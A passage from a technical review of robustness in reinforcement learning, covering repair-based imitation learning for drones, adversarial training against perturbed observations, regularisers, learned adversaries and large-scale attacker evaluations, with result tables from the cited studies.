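2. From each point, it tries the original action, up to four others sampled from the policy, and three suggested by simple rules, such as climbing. After each one, the current policy flies on for up to 20 actions. An action counts as a repair if the drone makes progress without failing, and does so again in a second flight. The original action must also fail again or do clearly worse.
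3. The policy trains on these repairs. It also trains on its own existing actions in states where it was doing well, so that it keeps them.

Over three rounds, the success rate on 3,005 test routes rose from 46.4% to 57.6%, then 66.0%, then 67.5%, and the collision rate fell from 38.6% to 19.1%. The last gain is within the noise, since flying the same policy twice can change the result by up to two points. In environments where the drone had never trained, success rose by less, from 36.9% to 46.2%.

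Testing each candidate action by letting the policy fly on afterwards made a large difference. When Wu and colleagues labelled every saved point with a standard obstacle-avoidance action, without this test, success fell by 6.6 points. Training on a randomly chosen rule-based suggestion raised it by 2.8 points, and training only on suggestions that the policy could complete raised it by 15.2 points. An avoidance action that looks sensible may lead to a place where this particular policy gets stuck or loses its way.

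To see whether labels expire, they went back to the 1,048 points at which the first round had found a repair and let later policies continue the flight:

| Policy that flies on | The repair works | The original, failed action works |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 81% | 27% |
| After round 1 | 87% | 57% |
| After round 2 | 87% | 63% |
| After round 3 | 89% | 67% |

The repairs generally still worked after the policy changed, but most of the actions labelled "bad" no longer led to failure. In one recorded case, the same action led to a crash when the original policy continued the flight and to a completed flight when the next policy did. Whether an action repairs a failure depends on the policy that continues the flight, as with holding at 60 m in the braking example. Training a later policy to avoid the recorded bad actions would have penalised an action that now worked at more than half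 of these points. Wu and colleagues train only towards the repairs and don't penalise the original actions.

The old repairs still worked, but they were less useful for further training because the second policy failed in different places. A flight ends at its first failure, so later problems on the same route stay hidden until the earlier one is fixed. On routes where both the original and second policies failed, the two failures were typically 40 m apart, compared with 13 m when one policy flew the same routes twice. Training the second policy again on the first round's repairs gave a success rate of 60.3%, while a new round of failures and repairs gave 66.0%. Collecting twice as many points from the original policy at the start gave 63.0%.

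### When stored data are enough

For a learner that can copy its expert exactly, fixed data may be all it needs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid the squared horizon by bounding the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of adding up error rates step by step. With a consistent expert, the loss in reward is at most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

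with probability 1 − δ. In this formula J is the total reward, R is its range, n is the number of recorded runs, and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. The horizon enters only through R, provided the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as most networks do. Without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can do better in general. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the run.

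This result assumes an expert who makes almost no mistakes, and an unsafe agent's own recordings are far from error-free demonstrations of safe behavior. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that once an expert errs more than about once per run (an error rate of about 1% for a horizon of 100), the number of stored runs needed to match an error-free expert grows exponentially with the horizon. If the learner instead queries the same flawed expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the number needed grows only polynomially.

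Broad coverage also helps, even if the learner can't copy the expert exactly. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert did, as Spencer and colleagues assume, the bound becomes the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 5, u = 1 and the earlier numbers, that is 5 instead of 100. Mistakes must also be recoverable, because a large u cancels this advantage. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes a method called DART that widens coverage by including expert demonstrations with a limited amount of noise, which can show the expert recovering from small deviations.

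Fixed data also work reasonably well when a model's outputs have little effect on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues tested programs that read handwritten words one letter at a time, using their guess for the previous letter as an extra input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this only to 85.5%, since most of the input was the image of the current letter.

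Old data also stays relevant after an update that changes the agent's behaviour only slightly. An argument in Ross and colleagues' proof shows that if a policy changes a fraction β of its decisions over a horizon of T steps, the share of time it spends in each state shifts by at most 2Tβ in total, where 2 would mean no overlap. For a horizon of 100, changing one decision in a thousand gives a limit of 0.2, so at least 90% of the state distribution stays the same. Changing one in a hundred gives a limit of 2, which guarantees nothing. The Atari agents show that a small step in the parameters doesn't ensure a small change in behaviour. AeroRSI's third step is meant to limit changes in behaviour, and when Wu and colleagues left out the policy's existing good actions in the first round, the collision rate rose from 29.5% to 32.0%.

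## Classifier-style adversarial training applied to what agents observe

From 2017, several groups applied the adversarial training method used for image classifiers to agents almost unchanged. At each training step, an attack alters the agent's observation within a small limit. The agent chooses an action based on the altered observation, the environment responds according to its true state, and the learning algorithm updates the policy using the result. This seems to avoid the need for labels, since the reward measures how well the agent did, and the agent keeps producing new experience as it changes.

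### Early attempts

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, trained an agent on the Atari game Pong until it reached the best possible score. They kept training it while random noise or a one-step gradient attack altered every frame, then stopped training and tested it. The retrained agent withstood the one-step attack, sometimes with larger changes than those used in training. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still work. They also mapped which action the agent chose for images close to a single frame. Small changes to the image often led to a different action, and retraining seemed to divide the map into even smaller regions. The agent had probably learned to cope with one attack without becoming less sensitive to small changes in general.

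The same experiments showed that an attack's effect depends heavily on which frames it alters. Altering about 120 frames per game, at moments when the agent expected to score, did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per game.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked agents that had almost finished learning Pong and Breakout, altering each frame with a fixed probability. The agents used deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action so that the agent can choose the highest. Scores fell and then recovered when the probability was 20% or 40%, but didn't recover within the experiment when it was 80% or 100%. Deep Q-networks learn from random batches of past steps stored in a replay buffer, and Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the buffer holds enough altered frames for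 the batches to reflect them. The recovered agents played almost as well as before on clean frames, and better than agents that hadn't been attacked during training when every frame was altered.

Pong scores run from −21 to +21. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that classifier-style adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, which is still a losing score. They also trained their own agent this way, attacking half the frames, and tested it with a ten-step attack instead of a one-step attack, under almost the same size limit (about 0.004 of the pixel range). The agent scored −21 under attack and 10.1 on clean frames, where an ordinary agent scored a perfect 21. Mądry and colleagues saw the same weakness earlier in image classifiers trained against a single large step.

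In a third early study, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label, whereas many wrong actions do an agent little harm. Their attack therefore looked for the change to the agent's observations that would lead it to the action with the lowest estimated value. Agents retrained under this attack on four simulated control tasks did better than ordinary agents when the researchers changed physical properties such as the mass of a cart or the power of an engine. On the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the gains came mainly where the engine was only just strong enough. The paper did not report how the retrained agents performed with altered observations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents had learned to resist the attack.

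In all three studies, the agents could already do the task, or nearly so, before the attacks began.

### A decision problem with false observations

Zhang and colleagues argued that classifier-style adversarial training lacked a theory suited to agents, and proposed the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) for each state s, and the attacker may show the agent any state in B(s) in place of s. The agent acts on the state it is shown, but the environment transitions from the true state.

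For a fixed policy, finding the worst attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the observations it can show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Standard methods can therefore compute a policy's worst-case performance, at least in small problems. Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy does not always exist.

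Their proof uses three states in a circle. The agent can either stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns one point for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can show any of the three states in place of any other. Four policies then have these values under the worst attack:

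| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

Without an attacker, the first policy is the best and earns 100 from every state. The attacker defeats it by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 everywhere else, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The random policy ignores its observations, so false ones don't affect it.

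To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must stay there whatever it sees. The attacker can show it state 1, so it must also stay when it sees state 1. But then it earns nothing when it really is in state 1, where the random policy earns 50. So no policy is best from all three states, whereas an ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state.

The attacker in this example is unusually powerful, and the result covers only policies that use the current observation alone. An agent that remembers earlier observations might do better. Zhang and colleagues leave that case open, along with other definitions of "best".

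### How altered experience can mislead the learner

The three-state example also suggests why altered observations in a replay buffer can disrupt training. Suppose the agent is in state 1, the attacker shows it state 2, and it stays. The buffer then contains a record of staying in state 2 and earning nothing, alongside clean records of the same choice earning a point. The network learns a value between the two, which depends on how often and where the attack occurred. When the policy changes, the attacker's best choices change too, so the older records describe an attack that no longer happens. Smaller alterations make the records less wrong, but unlike changes to a classifier's training photographs, they can still affect which states the agent reaches next.

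Zhang and colleagues report unstable training and poor results but did not isolate the cause. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*: the effects of altered observations build up along a trajectory. If the attack is too strong, the agent can't do the task and gets no useful reward to learn from, and if it is too weak, the agent learns nothing about resisting it. The right strength also depends on the agent's state. Losing sight of its position may not matter much to an agent on open ground, but it can make crossing a narrow bridge impossible. Image classifiers usually train with the same limit on the size of the alteration for all inputs, but a single limit that suits every state of an agent's task is hard to find.

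### Penalising changes in the action

Instead of training on altered trajectories, Zhang and colleagues proposed to make the policy less sensitive to small changes in its observations. Their reasoning starts from a bound on how much value the worst attacker can take away. With a correction to the constant by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, it reads:

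$$\max_{s}\big(V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big)\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

V is the policy's value without an attacker, V with a tilde is its value under the worst attacker, and R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. D_TV is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities for the true and the altered observation. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are the same, to 1, when no action is possible under both observations.

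The constant is the sum of two losses. A changed action can earn a different immediate reward, which contributes 2R_max/(1 − γ). It can also lead the agent to different states later, which contributes 2γR_max/(1 − γ)². The original version omitted the division by 1 − γ in the first term. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the correction raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000.

The constant is so large that the bound is nearly useless as a guarantee. In the three-state example, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D_TV is below 0.005. In practice, the bound is useful because it identifies a quantity to reduce during training.

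For agents with continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the policy network typically outputs an average action μ(s), and the agent adds random variation with covariance Σ. The method adds this penalty, called a regulariser, to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\frac12\sum_s\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

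Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts on accurate observations and collects trajectories as usual.
2. For each state in them, the algorithm looks for the allowed alteration that would change the action most.
3. It updates the policy to raise the reward and shrink that change.

An ordinary gradient search can't start in the second step because the gradient is zero at the unaltered observation. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds random noise to the search, and the other computes an upper limit on how far the action can move across all allowed changes to the observation.

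The inner maximum resembles the one in Mądry's formula, but it compares the policy's action on the altered observation with its action on the true one, so nobody needs to know the correct action. A similar penalty for Q-networks applies when an alteration could make another action look better than the original choice, much as if that choice were a classifier's label. The false observations appear only in the penalty, so they never lead the agent into bad situations while it collects experience.

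Zhang and colleagues compared this method with direct adversarial training on simulated robots that learn to hop or walk. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from freshly collected trajectories. The table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the strongest of five attacks:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
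| Ordinary | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Attack on half the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Attack on every step | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| Regulariser, noisy search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

After direct adversarial training, agents could hardly move, even with accurate observations. PPO has no replay buffer, so stale records can't explain this collapse. The regulariser preserved ordinary performance and improved the reward under attack on all three robots, although Hopper and Walker2d still lost at least half their reward.

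This was a rather weak version of adversarial training, however. The attack used during training chose the observation with the lowest estimated value. Zhang and colleagues criticise this approach because the estimate describes the false state, not the effect of the agent's action in the true one. Against an ordinary Walker2d agent, the attack lowered the reward only from 4,620 to 4,589. Training against it was still disastrous, which suggests that the recipe is fragile. But the learning settings had been tuned for ordinary training, and a better attack or more careful tuning might have given a less extreme result.

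Tests with a second algorithm, which does use a replay buffer, gave similar but less dramatic results. Taking the median of 11 training runs on each of five tasks, attacking every training step lowered ordinary performance on four tasks and reward under attack on four. On a pole-balancing task, attacks reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 1,000 to 92, and the adversarially trained agent's reward fell to 82. An agent trained with one version of the regulariser still scored 1,000 under attack.

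In the Atari game BankHeist, an ordinary agent scored 1,308 without an attack and 56 with one. An adversarially trained agent scored 1,126 and 9, and an agent trained with the regulariser scored 1,235 and 1,232. In Pong, the regularised agent kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, and the upper limits proved that no allowed alteration could change any of its actions in the test games. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, the proof covered 47.5% of the actions. These proofs apply only to actions in the states the agent visited. Zhang and colleagues note that guaranteeing total reward is infeasible for most tasks because the environment is too complex to analyse.

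Later attacks were stronger. Andam and colleagues used a much larger set of learned attackers to cut the score of a Walker2d agent trained with this regulariser from 6,129 to about 401, although agents trained with additional penalties held up better. The regulariser is still useful in training against learned attackers, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes it as essential for stable training on tasks with many input dimensions.

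### Robots trained on labelled demonstrations

Missing labels and changing data can't be the whole problem, because a similar method also caused trouble for robot controllers that had labels and a fixed dataset. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another, the follow network, maps 541 laser distance measurements to one of seven movements. Both networks learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning.

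An attack on the laser readings could make an ordinarily trained follow network drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it. To prevent this, Lechner and colleagues extended adversarial training from small neighbourhoods around the examples to any labelled region of inputs, which they call a safety domain:

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_i}L\big(z_i,f_\theta(x)\big)\right]$$

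The first part is the ordinary loss on the n demonstrations. The second is the worst loss in each of k regions D, where z is the required answer and λ sets the weight of this part. The regions contained laser readings of an obstacle very close in front, and the required answer was any movement except forward. The training computed an upper bound on the loss over each region, so a low enough bound proves that the network never outputs forward movement in that region.

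The researchers tried three increasingly strict versions of the rule and ran each network through seven scenarios with the real robot:

| Readings for which the robot must not drive forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
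| One beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The networks with a rule were immune to the attack but drove worse. With the mildest rule, the robot failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway. With the next stricter rule, it also failed to pass through a gate. In these places a robot has to drive forward with objects nearby, and both networks failed only while driving forward. The test covered only seven scenarios on one robot, but failures rose steadily as the rule got stricter, and the robot never passed a scenario under a stricter rule that it had failed under a milder one.

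Lechner and colleagues distinguish three types of error. A *transient error* is a wrong answer at a single input when the answers to all nearby inputs are right. A *systematic error* affects all the data, as when a controller always steers too far left. A *conditional error* is an average loss that is high in one region of inputs and low elsewhere. They classify the follow network's failures as conditional because they occurred near the edge of the forbidden region.

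The gesture network made transient errors. The researchers gave it ordinary adversarial training, with changes of one or two steps on the 256-step colour scale. Accuracy on clean validation images fell from 98.4% to 92.8% with one step and to 71.9% with two. Over the seven scenarios, the network without adversarial training and the one-step network each misread two gestures in a way that switched the robot's mode. The two-step network misread 18, spread over all the scenarios, even though the changes used in its training were too small for people to see.

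The paper also includes a theorem that a network trained with safety domains has an expected loss inside them no higher than its expected loss outside. Training continues until the worst loss in every domain is at most a threshold δ, so the expected loss inside is also at most δ. To show that the expected loss outside is at least δ, the paper assumes that the total training loss can't fall below δ, meaning that the demonstrations are too hard to fit that well. The proof needs this to hold for the ordinary part of the loss alone, which is a stronger requirement. Given that, the theorem follows almost immediately. It compares two regions for the same network, so it doesn't prove that the network does worse outside the domains than an ordinary one would; the evidence for that comes from the robot.

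Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, returned to the question with 456 models on three tasks. They tried larger networks, smoother activation functions, other training settings and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

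On gesture recognition, this narrowed the gap considerably. The most accurate ordinary network classified 94.1% of new test images correctly, but only 0.8% of validation images under attack. A large vision transformer trained with weight perturbation scored 88.9% and 89.7% on the same two measures, compared with 47.2% and 58.0% without weight perturbation.

The other tasks improved less. In a driving simulator, most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in the weather conditions they had trained on, but no network trained against the larger attacks could drive safely. Larger networks and vision transformers coped better than the original design, but adversarial training still hurt performance in autumn and at night, which were not in the training data. For the follow robot, using a network with 16 times as many parameters raised accuracy by only a few points. None of the networks with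 a proven rule reached 80%, which the earlier robot tests had suggested was necessary.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss in accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving and follow-robot results support a negative conclusion, but the best gesture network's results are hard to reconcile with a claim that strong.

### Unsafe behaviour with accurate observations

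Most of these methods protect an agent against false observations. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, call this problem security and distinguish it from safety, which concerns how the agent behaves without interference. They point out that an attacker who alters sensor readings can force even a provably safe driving policy into a collision.

A policy can also resist every small alteration and still be unsafe. The car from the earlier example holds its speed until the wall is 30 m away, although it needs 40 m to stop. If its distance reading can be wrong by up to 1 m, an alteration can change its action only between 29 and 31 m. The regulariser would penalise this sensitivity but would not favour braking earlier, because a safe policy that starts braking at 42 m is just as sensitive around 42 m. A policy that never brakes hits the wall at full speed, yet its penalty is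 zero because no alteration changes its action.

Training for robustness can still change behaviour when observations are accurate. The regularised Humanoid agent earned more reward than the ordinary one without an attack, and Pattanaik's agents coped better with changed masses and engines. But neither method directs these improvements at a particular known failure.

The follow robot's rule comes closer to repair because it also applies when an object really is 20 cm away. But like the car's braking rule, it works only if someone can state the requirement for a single output.

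## Training against an adversary that learns

Most attacks in those early experiments used false observations, each chosen for its effect on the agent's next action. Agents often recover from one bad action, so these attacks may do little lasting harm, and training against them gives little protection. A learned adversary is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's total reward over a run. Because it trains against the current agent, its attacks change as the agent does.

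### Taking turns

With θ for the agent's parameters and φ for the adversary's, the goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the adversary influences either the states or what the agent observes of them. As in Mądry's formula, one side searches for the worst case and the other adapts to it, but the worst case is now a whole policy instead of a change to one input. An exact solution is out of reach for all but small tasks, so the two sides take turns:

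1. Freeze the agent and run it together with the adversary. At every step, the adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Update the adversary with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Freeze the adversary, run the two together again, and update the agent to raise its reward.
3. Return to step 1 and collect new runs.

Nobody has to label an action, and the training data always come from recent versions of both policies.

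Suppose the braking car starts to brake when its distance reading is 40 m or less, and the adversary can shift the reading by up to 1 m. Without interference, the car stops just in time. In step 1, the adversary finds that most shifts change nothing, but showing 41 m when the car is at 40 m makes it hold for one more time step and hit the wall at 4.5 m/s. In step 2, holding at a reading of 41 m leads to crashes, so if the reward penalises crashes, the agent learns to brake earlier, say at 42 m. The adversary can still delay braking from 42 m to 40 m, but the car now stops in time. The regulariser, which only penalises changes in the action, would not favour this repair.

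### Forces and false observations

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues let the adversary push the agent. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For instance, more friction than expected resembles a force opposing motion at the points of contact. An agent that withstands well-chosen pushes should therefore cope with a different floor or a heavier body. Their adversary pushed the foot of a simulated hopping robot, both feet of a walking one, and the torso and feet of a running one.

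For each task, 50 agents were trained against the adversary from different random seeds. On four of the five tasks, these agents received more reward on average than ordinarily trained agents, even when tested without the adversary. The fifth task was too easy to show a difference. Image classifiers, in contrast, usually lose some accuracy on clean inputs after adversarial training.

An adversary can also choose some of the agent's actions. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained agents to drive in a racing simulator, where the adversary chose one action after every ten of the agent's. The penalty for a crash was 2.5 points. Under attack from a learned adversary, agents trained without interference lost 2.5 points per run to crashes, those trained with random actions mixed in lost 2.1, and those trained against an adversary lost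 1.0. Random actions rarely cause a crash because steering a car into a wall takes several actions in the same direction.

Each of these agents had ten separate estimates of an action's value. When Pan and colleagues also penalised actions on which the estimates disagreed, and rewarded the adversary for seeking them out, the loss fell to 0.1 points. The penalty barely helped agents trained with random actions, which still lost 2.0 points. These are the best averages that each type of agent reached, so typical results were probably worse.

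Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built on their state-adversarial decision process and trained an adversary that alters the agent's observations. Training the agent is harder against this adversary than against one that pushes it, because the agent can't work out its true state from the latest observation alone and may need to remember earlier ones. An agent that is only pushed still sees its true state, so its task remains an ordinary decision problem as long as the adversary is frozen.

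A small grid world illustrates the difference. An adversary that shifted the agent's apparent position by one cell drove an otherwise perfect policy into a trap again and again. A planner then computed a policy with a memory of eight internal states, which earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary. Such planners can't handle large tasks, so for simulated robots Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. The table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the lowest average under six types of attack:

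| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Regulariser only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned adversary, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
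| Learned adversary, LSTM and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Rewards are negative where the attack tricked the robot into moving backwards. Without memory, the agents trained against a learned adversary did worse under attack than those with the regulariser on all four tasks, although according to the paper's text they did better on Hopper and Walker2d. With memory, they did better than the regularised agents on those two tasks. On Ant, training against a learned adversary gave little protection until Zhang and colleagues added the regulariser. Ant's observations consist of 111 numbers, compared with 11 or 17 for the other tasks, and an adversary that has to choose an alteration for each number needs a lot of experience to become dangerous.

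Learned sensor errors can also defeat a good conventional controller. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports that an expert controller for steering a wind farm's turbines did very well with accurate readings, but that four of the adversaries cut the farm's power output to about what it would be with no steering.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

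Training a second policy roughly doubles the amount of experience needed. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this by working out what an attacker could achieve from runs that the agent has already recorded. Their worst-case-aware training works as follows:

1. For each recorded state, compute bounds on the actions that the policy could take across all allowed alterations of the observation.
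2. Train a second value network, which assumes that an attacker will always pick the worst action within these bounds.
3. Update the policy to favour actions that have a high value both with and without an attacker. Add the regulariser, weighted towards states where a wrong action would cost most.

The second network learns to predict the target

$$y_t = r_t+\gamma\min_{a\in A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})}\underline{Q}(s_{t+1},a)$$

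where r is the recorded reward, A with the subscript "adv" is the set of actions an attacker could cause, and the underlined Q is the network's own estimate of the worst-case value. At 40 m, the adversary can show the braking car any reading from 39 to 41 m. If the policy brakes at 40 m or less, an attacker can cause either braking or holding, and the target uses the value of holding, which includes the crash. If the policy brakes at 42 m or less, it brakes at all these readings, and the target contains no crash. The bounds may include actions that no alteration can really cause, so the estimate tends to err on the side of caution.

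On a simulated walking task, Liang and colleagues compared worst-case-aware training with PA-ATLA, a form of alternating training with a more efficient adversary. The PA-ATLA adversary picks a harmful action, then a gradient search finds the false observation that leads the agent to take it. Worst-case-aware training earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack, with about half the training data and half the time. The agent it produced walked with its body lowered, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting to its attacker.

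Advis, a more recent method from Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou's *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), does not use the second value network. It reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the run would have been under attack. If the agent chose an action with probability 0.5, and the worst alteration would have lowered this to 0.1, the step gets a weight of 0.2. The weights multiply along the run, so ten such steps leave a weight of about one ten-millionth, and the run hardly counts. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each run and gradually increases the size of the simulated attack.

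### How strong the adversary should be

Researchers can limit an attack on an image classifier to changes that leave the image recognisable. No similar limit exists for agents, because the harm from an attack depends on what happens afterwards. Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. When Pan and colleagues introduced their adversary at the start of training, the agent earned no reward, so they let the agent drive alone for the first 550,000 steps.

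Training can be unstable even with a well-chosen limit. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary may learn faster than the agent and produce overly aggressive disturbances. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), the rewards of several existing methods fluctuated or rose slowly as their adversaries improved.

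The right attack strength also varies within a single run, as in the narrow-bridge example of Schott and colleagues. Attacks near the bridge can usefully teach the agent to take another route if there is one, but they must stay weak enough for the agent to cross if the bridge is the only way.

Schott and colleagues turn this into a condition on the attack. For a state s and action a, an attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if

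$$Q^{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

The three Q values are the returns that the best possible policy could still earn under the attack ξ, under the worst allowed attack, and without any attack. If the return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, α = 0.6 permits only attacks under which the best policy could still earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A strong attack may meet this condition on open ground, but on the bridge only a weak one does.

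The best policy for a large task is unknown, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A network predicts the copy's return for each state and attack size. At every step, the algorithm checks 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws a size at random, usually below that limit. The method learns only the size of the attack, and a gradient attack determines the direction of the alteration.

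Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting with an agent that could already run and training it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size and did worse against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. The agent trained with α = 0.6 did better still at every attack size tested and kept more of its ordinary performance. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments used only three random seeds per setting and tested only attacks on observations.

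A lower α also makes the agent more cautious. Roughly, the agent prefers a safer action when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary return. For a detour that lowers ordinary return by 10 points, the worst case must improve by more than 15 points at α = 0.6, but only by about 4.3 at α = 0.3. In a grid world where an adversary could alter the results of the agent's moves, an agent that planned for the full worst case stayed away from the path to the goal, while one that planned with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

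### Tests against thousands of attackers

A high reward during adversarial training is hard to interpret. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that the agent may be strong or its adversary may be weak. The same problem affects tests of finished agents, because a badly tuned attacker makes any defence look good.

In their Advis paper, Andam and colleagues tested each finished agent against 2,328 attackers trained against it with different learning settings or random seeds. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216. To see whether so many attackers were necessary, they trained attackers with the same 432 settings against six defences and selected the strongest 5% for each. These groups had few settings in common, so the settings that work well against one defence are a poor guide to those that work against another. Average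 reward was also misleading. Of the five agents compared, the one with the highest average across attackers failed catastrophically against some of them.

The table gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under the strongest attacker. The "Radial" method trains on an upper bound of the usual loss under any allowed alteration. Training times are for HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO took 1.2 hours.

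| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.7 h |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.4 h |
| Regulariser | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 2.2 h |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4.6 h |
| Alternating training (2021) | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.5 h |
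| Worst-case-aware training | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.5 h |

Advis came first on all three tasks, but its lead on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper, it had the lowest reward without an attack. On Walker2d, it led only against the strongest attackers, and the regulariser did better when the average covered more than the strongest 2%.

Worst-case-aware training came last on every task, which is surprising given its success in 2022. This is probably because Andam and colleagues tested each method alone, without the regulariser that Liang and colleagues had included. When Andam and colleagues added it back in their companion paper on regularisation, the reward under the strongest attacker rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah, from 596 to 1,151 on Hopper and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. Two of these results are well above those of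 Advis. The alternating methods were also tested without the regulariser, and the 2021 version without memory, although both the regulariser and memory had helped in the original experiments. The ranking therefore compares individual techniques, and someone choosing a defence would probably combine several.

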